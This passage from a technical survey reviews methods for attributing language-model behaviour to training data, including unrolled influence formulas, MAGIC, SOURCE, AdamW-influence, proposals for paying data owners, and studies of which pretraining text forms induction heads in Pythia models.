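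Part of this agreement is easy to achieve, because training on a language helps most with that same language, and any reasonable method would detect that. The amounts agreed much less well than the pattern. With German as the test language, the absolute differences between the two sets of values added up to 10.6. That is nearly as large as the greatest possible fall in loss, since an untrained model with this vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5. The in-run formula assumed SGD while the training used Adam, which may explain the gap.

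After rescaling the values, Cao and colleagues could still use them to predict the loss for other mixtures of languages. For most languages, the predictions were about as good with in-run values as with exact ones, though for French and Korean the errors more than doubled. In a separate test with six languages, the pattern of values was nearly identical in models with 50 million and 243 million parameters. A formula fitted to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters also predicted the losses of 3.2-billion-parameter models well. Developers might therefore be able to measure how languages help each other in a small run and apply the results to a larger one.

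Other researchers use the scores to choose data during training. *OPUS* (2026) selects pretraining text at every step with ghost products scaled for AdamW. *PRISM* (2026) uses them to select fine-tuning examples without validation data.

In *DAiSy*, Fan and Jaggi (2026) trained models with 124 million and 720 million parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. Their program computes a separate AdamW-scaled score for each document during the ordinary backward pass, even when several documents share a sequence. To save work, it recalculates the scaled test gradient only every 200 steps, and the scoring adds about 5.6% to the computation.

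A small linear model then learns to predict these scores from a numerical summary of each document's content. The training program uses the model's predictions to choose the next documents from a pool 2 to 64 times larger than the batch. This gave lower test loss than random selection and earlier methods. The raw scores were too erratic to train the linear model, because a single extreme document could account for about 15% of the variation within a step. Fan and Jaggi replaced the scores with ranks, which are enough for choosing documents but don't preserve the sizes of the scores.

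### Paying data owners

Wang and colleagues propose paying the owners of training data, which requires these amounts. Copyright disputes such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft focus on outputs that nearly repeat a protected text. Wang and colleagues argue that this focus is too narrow. In their view, if a passage about a band helps a model write a story about a violinist, the passage's owner deserves a share of the royalties even though the two texts share no wording, and filtering out verbatim copies would not change that.

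Shapley values are attractive for paying data owners because, by the efficiency axiom, they add up to a known total. A company could set aside a fixed sum and divide it in proportion to the scores. But current scores would be a poor basis for payment. Scores computed with an SGD formula for an AdamW run do not add up to the fall in loss, and Adam-based scores count leftover momentum many times over. Also, if 16% of texts have negative scores, the company must either charge their owners or set those scores to zero, in which case the remaining scores add up to more than the total gain.

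A more basic difficulty is that the program needs the test data from the first step, before anybody knows what users will ask the finished model. Whoever chooses the test data also decides who gets paid. A mathematical text favors researchers with papers on arXiv, and a collection of short stories would favor novelists. Wang and colleagues note that some tests, such as public benchmarks, exist before training begins. For requests that arrive later, they suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores afterward, which brings back the errors caused by gaps between checkpoints.

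Payments would also depend on when a text happened to be used in training. In the mathematics experiment, average scores shrank toward zero as training went on, so a text in an early batch could earn much more than an equally useful one in a late batch. Averaging over several runs with different data orders would reduce this unfairness, but each run would mean training the model again, and the average would not describe the particular model that earns the money.

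The evidence for individual texts comes from small models. GPT-2 small has less than a fiftieth of the parameters of OLMo 2 7B, and nobody knows whether one passage would still get a measurable share of the credit in a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Past contribution and future value

Matlin and colleagues argue that data's past contribution does not establish what it will add to the next model, which is what a developer buying data needs to know. Text that helped to form an ability may be redundant once the model has learned it, and other text may contribute little until the model has the necessary background. They therefore define a text's value relative to a particular checkpoint, the rest of the data mixture and the amount of training remaining. By this definition, a developer who buys more of the highest-scoring data could be paying for what the model has already learned.

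Scores for individual documents also don't show the effect of changing many documents at once. Matlin and colleagues discuss a study by Coalson and others that used influence functions to find the sources of toxic language in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated outlier tokens in harmless text. Targeting individual tokens during pretraining worked much better, cutting toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level.

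The examples with the highest individual scores may not make a good selection either, because they may all contain the same information. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports that its selection method, NASH, substantially outperforms choosing the examples with the highest retraining-based Shapley values.

Matlin and colleagues propose using attribution to find general properties of useful text, then testing those properties on new data. The test should include methods that need less compute and give every method the same total compute budget, counting the compute used for attribution. They say their position is wrong if the properties found through attribution can't beat simple quality classifiers under those conditions. Wang and colleagues' cleaned version of the Pile does not pass this test because the second model trained on texts that the first run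 had already scored.

Fan and Jaggi come closer, since their linear model scores documents that the language model has not yet seen. It updates its predictions every ten steps, which allows for changes in which documents are most useful. They also compared it with a method that uses much less compute and picks documents similar to the target text. That method did about as well when the pool of candidate documents was only two to four times the batch size, and the learned scores had a clear advantage only when the pool was at least 16 times the batch size.

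## Following a removed example to the end of the run

TracIn and in-run data Shapley credit an example with the change in loss at the step that used it, and do not account for later training. Later training can erase an early effect, as the last batch did for the first copy of the duplicated document, or amplify it. Measuring an example's effect on the finished model requires following the change it causes through every remaining update, which researchers call unrolling.

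### The unrolled formula

Suppose that example $z$ is in the batch at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps. If $\theta_T$ are the run's final weights and $\theta'_T$ are those of a replay without $z$ at that step, the run-specific leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a test example $z'$ is

$$\ell(\theta'_T, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z')$$

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* calls the difference between the two sets of weights SGD-influence and derives a way to estimate it without replaying the run.

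Under SGD, leaving out $z$ cancels its push on the weights. Right after step $s$, the difference $\delta$ between the two runs is therefore

$$\delta_{s+1} = \theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

From then on both runs train on the same batches, but their gradients differ a little because their weights do. To first order, the gap between the gradients is $H_t \delta_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $t$. Subtracting one run's update from the other's gives

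$$\delta_{t+1} \approx \delta_t - \eta_t H_t \delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Repeating this for every remaining step and multiplying by the test gradient gives the unrolled formula:

$$\ell(\theta'_T, z') - \ell(\theta_T, z') \approx \eta_s \, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z')^{\top} \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

In the product, the factors for later steps are to the left of those for earlier steps. TracIn's term for step $s$ omits this product and uses the test gradient at $\theta_s$ instead of at the final weights.

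In the one-weight model from the earlier sections, the curvature is always 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, every later step multiplies the difference by 0.9. Leaving the point 1 out of the first update makes the weight 0.1 lower. Twenty steps later, the difference is 0.012, about 12% of its original size, no matter which points the model trained on in between. The TracIn score for that first step is still 0.100.

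The curvature of a neural network's loss depends on the direction. In a direction where the curvature is 0.01, 98% of the effect is left after the same twenty steps. Where it is −1, as at the top of a hill, each step multiplies the effect by 1.1, and twenty steps make it 6.7 times as large. Very sharp directions can also amplify an effect. With a curvature of 21, each step multiplies the effect by −1.1, so it grows and changes sign at every step.

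The Hessian of a large model is too big to store, but the algorithm in *Data Cleansing* uses only its product with a single vector. The algorithm starts at the end of the run with $u$, the test gradient at the final weights. At each step, going backward, it scores every example in the batch by taking the dot product of $\eta_t u$ with that example's gradient. It then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. Software can compute $H_t u$ directly with about as much computation as a few gradients take, so one backward pass scores all training examples for one test example with somewhat more computation than training.

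The algorithm requires the weights, batch and learning rate from every step. For OLMo 2 7B, the 16-bit weights alone would take 13 petabytes. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (2021) reports that the original researchers also tried tracing back through only the last epoch, and that this still worked for finding harmful examples.

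### Data value embedding

That algorithm needs a new backward pass for each new test example. Wang and colleagues, in their work on temporal dependence, avoid this by separating the test gradient from the rest of the formula. The rest depends only on training, so they compute it once for each training example:

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

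This vector is the data value embedding of $z$. It estimates how the final weights would change if $z$ were missing from step $s$. To score a test example, the program computes the example's gradient at the final weights and takes the dot product of that gradient with each embedding. The test example can therefore come from a user long after training ends, whereas in-run data Shapley needs it from the first step.

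To avoid computing Hessians, Wang and colleagues use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which estimates a batch's curvature from its gradients: $H_t \approx \sum_{x \in B_t} g_x g_x^{\top}$, where $g_x$ is the gradient of example $x$ at step $t$. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. During training, the program saves a compressed gradient for every example in every batch.
2. After training, it starts from the last batch. No later step can alter the effect of these examples, so each embedding is just the learning rate times the gradient.
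3. It moves back one batch at a time and computes $e = \eta\,(g - Mg)$ for each example, where the matrix $M$ is the sum of $e g^{\top}$ over all examples in later batches.
4. It adds the current batch's products to $M$ and continues.

Suppose a model has one weight, a learning rate of 0.1, and two steps with gradients of 2 and then 1. The last example's embedding is 0.1, which makes $M$ equal to 0.1. The first example's embedding is $0.1 \times (2 - 0.1 \times 2) = 0.18$, but would be 0.2 without the second step. In a larger model, the reduction is greater when the later gradient points in a similar direction to the earlier one, so an early text loses influence if many similar texts follow.

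The approximated curvature can never be negative, so the method can represent how later training erases an effect, but not how directions of negative curvature amplify it.

Wang and colleagues compress each gradient to 1,024 numbers per linear layer. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 96 such layers in its main blocks, so a full Pythia run of 146 million sequences would need about 29 terabytes at two bytes per number. Their test, on 1% of the Pile, took 171 gigabytes. The backward calculation processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient program for influence functions. LoGRA is slower because it has to process all the training data again with the finished model.

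The Pythia and OLMo releases don't include gradients for individual examples. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest computing gradients at the next checkpoint and treating everything between two checkpoints as a single update. With Pythia's usual spacing, this would merge 1,000 updates into one.

They checked the embeddings against real replays only on small classifiers of handwritten digits. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the true effects of removing an image from the last of ten epochs, and 0.68 for removing it from all ten. They trained these networks with plain SGD, which the formula assumes.

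### When examples matter most in a Pythia run

Wang and colleagues then trained Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile and measured each batch's average influence on the final loss on held-out Pile text. Influence was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually until the end.

They explain this by the size of the gradients and the erasing effect of later steps. Gradients are large in roughly the first 2,000 steps, so examples seen then move the weights a long way, and the much smaller gradients that follow don't fully undo the movement. Examples in the long middle stretch have ordinary gradients, and many later steps erode their effect. Examples near the end have similar gradients, but little training follows to erode theirs.

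In an experiment with GPT-2, Wang and colleagues used an exact copy of a training passage about a military video game as the test example. After the first of three epochs, the highest-scoring training text was a different passage, about the history of war. The original ranked first only after the second and third epochs. It had fallen in the low stretch of the first epoch, so later training weakened its effect.

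The curve for the Pythia run shows how much an example mattered per unit of learning rate, rather than how much the loss would change without it, because the researchers divided each batch's score by its learning rate. This division raises both ends of the curve, since the learning rate climbed from near zero over the first 2,000 steps and declined later in the run. The run also used AdamW, while the scores assume SGD, and the researchers did not replay the run without particular examples.

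A separate experiment gives the pattern some indirect support. Selecting training batches by their similarity to held-out text improved the model, and selecting batches this way only before step 2,000 and after step 20,000 gave 96% of the improvement from doing it throughout. GPT-2 trained from scratch had the same three phases. But there was no late rise when Wang and colleagues continued training an already trained model on the Pile.

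### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method for cases where only a few checkpoints exist. SOURCE divides the run into segments, such as early, middle and late. It assumes that gradients and curvature vary randomly around a fixed average within each segment, and estimates that average from the segment's checkpoints.

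This assumption turns a product of thousands of matrices into a single expression. In a direction with average curvature $h$, a segment of $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies an earlier effect by

$$(1 - \eta h)^K \approx e^{-\eta K h}$$

For the twenty steps in the one-weight model, this gives 13.5% instead of 12.2%. SOURCE also needs the effect of using an example within the segment. Without a data order, it treats every step as equally likely to have used the example. Adding up the effects over all $K$ steps, for an example with gradient $g$, gives

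$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta K h}}{h}\, g$$

If $\eta K h$ is large, the result is close to $g/h$, the gradient divided by the curvature, as in the influence function. If it is small, the result is close to $\eta K g$, the sum of the example's individual updates, as in TracIn. The table gives the change in weight for a gradient of 1 at each of 20 steps, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Curvature | Sum of pushes | Step-by-step unrolling | SOURCE | Influence function |
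|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 100 |

The influence function is very inaccurate in the flat direction because it assumes training has continued until the weights settle, which would take thousands of steps there. SOURCE uses the segment's actual length instead, then multiplies each segment's result by the shrinking factors of the later segments.

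SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints, the learning rates and the number of steps, so it suits released models better than methods that need a record of every step. It takes roughly as much compute as calculating influence functions at each checkpoint used. Because it averages over positions within a segment, two copies of a document in the same segment get the same score, and SOURCE cannot recover the separate effect each copy had in that particular run.

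In retraining tests by Bae, Lin and colleagues, SOURCE predicted the effects of removing data better than earlier methods did. Its advantage was greatest where influence functions work poorly, such as for models that had not converged or were trained in several stages.

### MAGIC: differentiating through a replayed run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the derivative of an entire training run without approximating the curvature. They give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. In the real run every $w_i$ is 1, and setting one to 0 removes that example. With the starting weights and data order fixed, the final test loss $f$ depends only on these example weights. The predicted change from removing a set $R$ of examples is

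$$f(\text{without } R) - f(\text{actual}) \approx -\sum_{i \in R} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

Like SGD-influence, MAGIC computes the derivatives by working backward from the test loss, but it differentiates the optimizer's actual update rule, including Adam's running averages. Each derivative is exact, but the prediction made from it is approximate because it extrapolates linearly from $w_i = 1$ to $w_i = 0$.

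The backward pass needs the weights and optimizer state from every step, in reverse order. MAGIC gets them from REPLAY, an algorithm introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY stores a few checkpoints and repeats the updates from the nearest earlier one whenever it needs another state, as *GUILD* (2026) explains in an application to imitation learning. The number of stored states grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a 1,000-step run needs about ten at a time.

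MAGIC therefore needs everything required to repeat a run exactly, but not a saved copy of every step. In practice, it takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and it must be repeated for each new test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this compute by estimating the derivatives for many test examples together.

To test the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random groups of examples and retrained with everything else fixed. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights. The earlier methods did no better than chance on Gemma. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the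 share of data removed rose toward 20%, because the straight-line approximation gets worse with larger changes.

MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that doubling a small change to an example's weight should roughly double the change in the result. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the analysis after a few hundred steps is often enough, but doing so ignores the effects of the data used in those steps. Changing the recipe doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained, because the scores would then describe a different run.

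### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of unrolling methods into three groups. First, a formula may not match the real training procedure, most often because it assumes the wrong optimizer. Second, the first-order approximation adds an error at each step. Third, machine-level noise, such as rounding, makes identical replays differ, but in their experiments this noise was small compared with the other errors.

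To correct the optimizer mismatch, they derived AdamW-influence, which follows changes in both of Adam's running averages as well as in the weights. At the step that loses the example, the gradient changes by $\delta g_s = -\nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$. At later steps it changes only because the weights differ, so $\delta g_t = H_t\, \delta\theta_t$. Leaving out the correction for the first steps, as before, the changes then develop as follows:

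$$\delta m_{t+1} = \beta_1\, \delta m_t + (1-\beta_1)\, \delta g_t, \qquad \delta v_{t+1} = \beta_2\, \delta v_t + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t\, \delta g_t$$

$$\delta\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta\theta_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\delta m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\epsilon} - \frac{m_{t+1}\,\delta v_{t+1}}{2\sqrt{v_{t+1}}\,(\sqrt{v_{t+1}}+\epsilon)^2}\right)$$

The $\delta m$ terms capture the delayed part of the example's direct effect on the parameters, and the $\delta v$ terms capture its effect on the size of other examples' updates.

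The calculation reuses Wang and colleagues' backward recursion and Gauss–Newton approximation. It takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version, and it needs the optimizer state at every step along with the gradients of individual examples. For the language models, Deng and colleagues kept only small random subsets of the weights and averaged the scores from ten subsets.

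They compared both formulas with real replays that left one example out of a step. The values are rank correlations for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.0001 | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
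| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A control experiment strongly suggests that the optimizer explains the gap. When Deng and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached 0.71 and AdamW-influence only 0.05.

These correlations are lower than MAGIC's, but Deng and colleagues predicted the effects of single examples, while Ilyas and Engstrom predicted the effects of removing 1% of the data at once. The scores therefore don't show how the two methods would compare on the same run.

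### Higher learning rates and longer runs

Even with the right optimizer, accuracy falls as the learning rate rises, because larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse. It also falls as more training follows the removed example. On the digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked examples almost perfectly in the last few batches at all three learning rates tested, but less well in earlier batches.

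The GPT-2 experiments show how quickly this can happen. With 512 training sequences of 256 tokens, a learning rate of 0.0001 and three epochs, the correlation was 0.67. Doubling the number of sequences raised the number of updates from 48 to 96, at a batch size of 32, and lowered the correlation to 0.33. At a tenth of the learning rate, the same doubling lowered the correlation only from 0.81 to 0.79.

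Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each score's error without retraining. On the digit classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the real errors. An investigator could use them to discard the least reliable scores, although nobody has shown that the method works for a language model.

They found that, when choosing training data, looking only a few steps ahead often works at least as well as unrolling the whole run. On handwritten digits, the best number of steps to look ahead was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

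### What this means for full pretraining

A Pythia run has 143,000 steps, so an example from the middle has more than 70,000 updates after it. The longest run in Deng and colleagues' accuracy tests of language models had 96 updates. The Llama test had 64, from one pass through 512 examples in batches of eight.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a much longer run, in which they trained a model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic for 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backward. At that rate, it grows by a factor of more than $10^{50}$ over 30,000 steps, which is beyond the range of 32-bit arithmetic, and 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative during the backward pass kept the scores finite, but their rank correlations with the results of retraining were 0.22 and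 0.17 for two seeds, neither distinguishable from chance.

Short stretches worked much better. In a 152-million-parameter model, the researchers continued training from four checkpoints for 100 steps each and attributed only those steps. The median correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. A plain dot product of gradients at the starting checkpoint, tried on two of these stretches, reached only 0.21 and 0.13, so following the effect matters even over 100 steps. In the smaller model, with 256 sequences per step, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. The usable distance also depended on batch size, so these numbers do not set a general limit.

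The growing derivative is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result that later training erodes most examples' effects, because an effect may shrink in most directions while growing in a few that eventually dominate the derivative. The Gauss–Newton approximation leaves out growth from negative curvature, which may be why the data value embeddings stayed finite over a whole Pythia run. The failed attempt to limit MAGIC's derivative shows that finite scores can still be inaccurate.

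Theory gives only weak guarantees for long runs. The error bound in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that does not grow with the length of the run, but they assume that curvature fades during training and that the sum of the learning rates over all steps stays within a fixed limit. A run with ten times as many steps would then need an average learning rate a tenth as high, and developers do not normally lower it that much when they train for longer.

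No unrolling method has been shown to recover the effect of one early document on a fully pretrained language model. Estimating an example's effect over a short stretch of training is more realistic. With a checkpoint, its optimizer state and the data order, a researcher could estimate how an example affected the model 100 steps later and check the estimate by replaying those steps. For examples near the end of a run, the same approach can estimate the effect on the final model, and the low learning rate at that stage should help.

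Even a score that is accurate for one run may be a poor guide to another. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs that differed only in batch size, optimizer or a numerical setting, the correlations between the runs' rankings were between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns for whole types of text were more stable. Fully worked arithmetic problems were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. Yet when the researchers deleted all of these problems and trained for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size.

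## Which data form induction heads, and when

Tracing a training example's effect works best over short stretches of training, and induction heads, a well-studied part of language models, form within such a stretch. An attention head is a component that, at each token, weights the earlier tokens and passes on information from those with the largest weights. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. If a story introduces "Professor Okafor" and "Professor" appears again later, the head raises the probability of "Okafor".

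An induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each position with the token just before it. In a text containing "Professor Okafor", the position of "Okafor" is marked "Professor". When "Professor" appears again, the induction head gives most of its attention weight to that position and copies the token there. To measure this, researchers feed the model a random string of tokens twice in a row and record how much weight the head gives to the correct position in the first copy. This prefix-matching score runs from 0 to 1.

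Induction heads are a good test case for attribution over time because they appear suddenly. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, and its induction-head score rose sharply between steps 1,200 and 2,000. This period is short, and it comes early enough in the run that retraining through it many times is practical.

### Scoring text by its effect on one head

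Most influence scores use the loss on a test example as their target. Chen and colleagues use the head's copying ability instead:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_h f^{\top} \, H_h^{-1} \, \nabla_h \ell(z)$$

Here $f$ measures how much the head's output raises the model's score for the correct next token in repeated random strings. The subscript $h$ means the gradients and the curvature cover only the head's weights. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss. A positive score means training on $z$ should strengthen the head.

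Computing the score from only one head's weights saves a lot of computation, but it leaves out indirect effects. For example, a text that helps the previous-token head also helps the induction head that depends on it.

Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to capture the transition, so Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest models (14M to 160M parameters) with the official settings and data order, saving checkpoints more often. They then scored every sequence from the period when the head formed, which was steps 1,000 to 1,999 for the 14M model (1,024,000 sequences) and the first 800 steps for the 160M model.

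The influence function assumes that training has converged, which is false in the middle of a sudden change. Lee and colleagues point out in their work on stagewise attribution that the function is unstable at checkpoints taken during such a change. The scores are therefore reliable only to the extent that retraining experiments confirm them.

### Removing and repeating the high-scoring text

In one set of runs, Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients of the highest-scoring sequences, usually about 10% of those scored. In another, they inserted extra copies of these sequences, at step 900 for the 14M model. Blocking the sequences delayed or weakened the induction head at all four model sizes, and repeating them made it form sooner. Blocking the same number of random sequences had little effect, and inserting random ones did not speed up the head's formation in the same way. The models reached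 similar final scores with either treatment, so the selected text mainly affected when the head formed.

Much of this text looks like junk. The top sequences include an XML file of color settings with long, nearly identical blocks of encoded data, LaTeX documents, database rows, and the letters "Aczg" repeated many times. Copying earlier text helps a model predict such sequences, because whatever followed a token last time usually follows it again.

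However, influence scores selected the text better than a simple count of repetitions would have. As a control, Chen and colleagues inserted other text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, also matched for subject area and unpredictability. The sequences chosen by influence score still had a larger effect.

They present these results as curves and give exact figures for a further experiment with synthetic text. The language model DeepSeek-V3 extracted about 900 templates from the 14M model's top 2,000 sequences and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding this text raised the prefix-matching score at the end of the training interval in all four models:

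| Model | Without synthetic text | With synthetic text | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12% |
| Pythia 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 | 11% |
| Pythia 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 | 16% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 | 10% |

These gains are modest and may only mean that the head formed slightly earlier, because a small shift in time visibly changes the score when the curve is steep.

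Choosing a single head as the target also matters more in larger models. In the 14M model, the interventions moved all the induction heads' scores in much the same direction. In the 160M model, one head's score fell by 0.26 while others rose, as if the heads had traded roles. A change in one head's score may therefore be a poor indicator of how well the whole model copies.

### A pattern spread through the whole corpus

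Chen and colleagues found no sign that a few special batches trigger the sudden transition. High-scoring sequences were spread evenly over the period. When the researchers replaced the high-scoring sequences in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later steps, both kinds of substitute worked better than random text. The score also kept rising when they blocked a random 95% of all sequences in the period.

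Leaving particular tokens out of the loss has a much larger effect. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings but left out the loss on every token that copying could predict. A token counted as predictable if it and the token before it had appeared together earlier in the sequence. This excluded 31.7% of tokens from the loss. By step 5,000, the model continued repeated random strings correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model and 93.5% for one trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8, compared with twelve in the ordinary model.

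Together, the two experiments give fairly good evidence that induction heads form because repeated pairs of tokens occur throughout ordinary text, and that no particular document is necessary. The top-ranked documents contain unusually many of these repeated pairs. The model would have learned to copy without any XML, though a list of influential documents could easily suggest otherwise.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) measured how much repetition induction heads need to form. The study trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two properties. Frequency is how often a token recurs, and reliability is how often the same token follows it as it did before. At a frequency of 10%, induction heads formed unless reliability was 20% or lower. At a reliability of 10%, they didn't form at any frequency. Reliability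 mattered more than twice as much as frequency. This helps explain why XML and LaTeX rank so high, since their tags and commands recur often and the same text tends to follow them.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the weight of copying tokens instead of removing them. In a 3-million-parameter model, giving zero weight to tokens strongly related to copying almost entirely prevented induction heads. Doubling or quadrupling their weight produced stronger heads that formed earlier. Models trained with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with fourfold weight often had three. They trained four models with different seeds for each setting, so these differences are unlikely to be due to one unusual run.

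### What follows for in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt, such as a few worked examples, without further training. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads produce much of this ability, and Chen and colleagues report causal evidence for it. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than over the first 50. In their experiments, this gap grew or shrank along with the induction head.

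The measure is weak because text repeats itself, so a model that copies well will predict later tokens better. Şahin and colleagues tested their copying-deprived model on 34 tasks whose answers cannot normally be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing five other country-capital pairs. It averaged 19.5%, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When they kept the correct answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. However, on a loss-based measure much like Chen and colleagues', the copying-deprived model got worse during training.

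Chen and colleagues' result therefore shows that the selected text affects copying and its benefits. It does not show that other kinds of in-context learning depend on induction heads, and Şahin and colleagues' result makes that dependence doubtful for simple tasks. They also trained a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, with similar results.

### The Bayesian influence function

Lee and colleagues found the sign changes in Pythia with the Bayesian influence function, which is the covariance between the losses on two examples across many sets of weights near a checkpoint:

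$$B(z, z') = \text{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(w, z),\, \ell(w, z')\big]$$

If the weights that suit $z$ also tend to suit $z'$, training more on $z$ should help with $z'$, and the score is positive. (Lee and colleagues use the opposite sign.) For small changes in the weights, the score is close to

$$B(z, z') \approx \nabla \ell(z)^{\top} \, \Sigma \, \nabla \ell(z')$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how far the sampled weights spread in each direction. In a smooth bowl with $n$ training examples, this spread is the inverse Hessian divided by $n$. The score then equals the ordinary influence function's prediction for deleting $z$. A neural network's Hessian often has no inverse, but the covariance still exists, including at checkpoints in the middle of training.

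*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) introduced the version for single checkpoints and reports that it matches the best classical influence functions and works on models with billions of parameters. The method samples weights by continuing training from the checkpoint with added random noise and a pull back toward the checkpoint. For Pythia 14M, Lee and colleagues drew 800 sets of weights and computed the influence between all pairs of tokens in 600 short sequences. The method doesn't require estimating the curvature first, but each query takes more computation, so it is better suited to studying small sets of examples at many checkpoints than to searching a whole corpus.

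Lee and colleagues use this score to predict what happens when a model switches from one way of solving a problem to another. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the sampled weights uses the new solution and the rest use the old one. The covariance then has two parts:

$$B(z, z') = \text{average covariance within each solution} + \pi(1-\pi)\, d_z \, d_{z'}$$

where $d_z$ is the difference between the average losses on $z$ under the two solutions. If the new solution lowers the loss on one text by 3 and on another by 1, the last term is 0.03 when 1% of the weights use it, 0.27 at 10% and 0.75 at 50%. If it instead raises the loss on the second text by 1, the term at 50% is −0.75. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, and it can also change sign.

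The argument treats learning as a gradual shift of probability between solutions, but a real training run has only one set of weights at a time. The sampler also stays close to its checkpoint and may never reach the other solution. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this theory and ordinary training is unproven, so the predictions need to be tested separately.

### Testing whether timing matters

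The toy network that learned about dogs and sparrows provides the cleanest test. It trained for 10,000 epochs, and Lee and colleagues removed "dog" for 100 epochs at a time. Removing "dog" harmed the learning of "cat" most around epoch 3,000 and helped it most around epoch 6,000. For "sparrow", the critical period came earlier. This shows that timing has a causal effect, though only a brief one, since Lee and colleagues measured the loss during the same 100 epochs.

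Their observations of Pythia are weaker evidence. In the 14M model, the influence between tokens that copying can predict began to change around step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. The first change came about a thousand steps before the induction head appeared in Chen and colleagues' 14M run, so it probably reflects something else the model was learning.

Lee and colleagues trained another 14M model, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and measured influence between random strings that shared no tokens, each repeated once. Influence between the repeated halves of different strings jumped, because the same heads now predicted both, while influence between the first halves stayed low. But the heads' scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the jump is better seen as a sign that the circuit was forming than as evidence of which data formed it.

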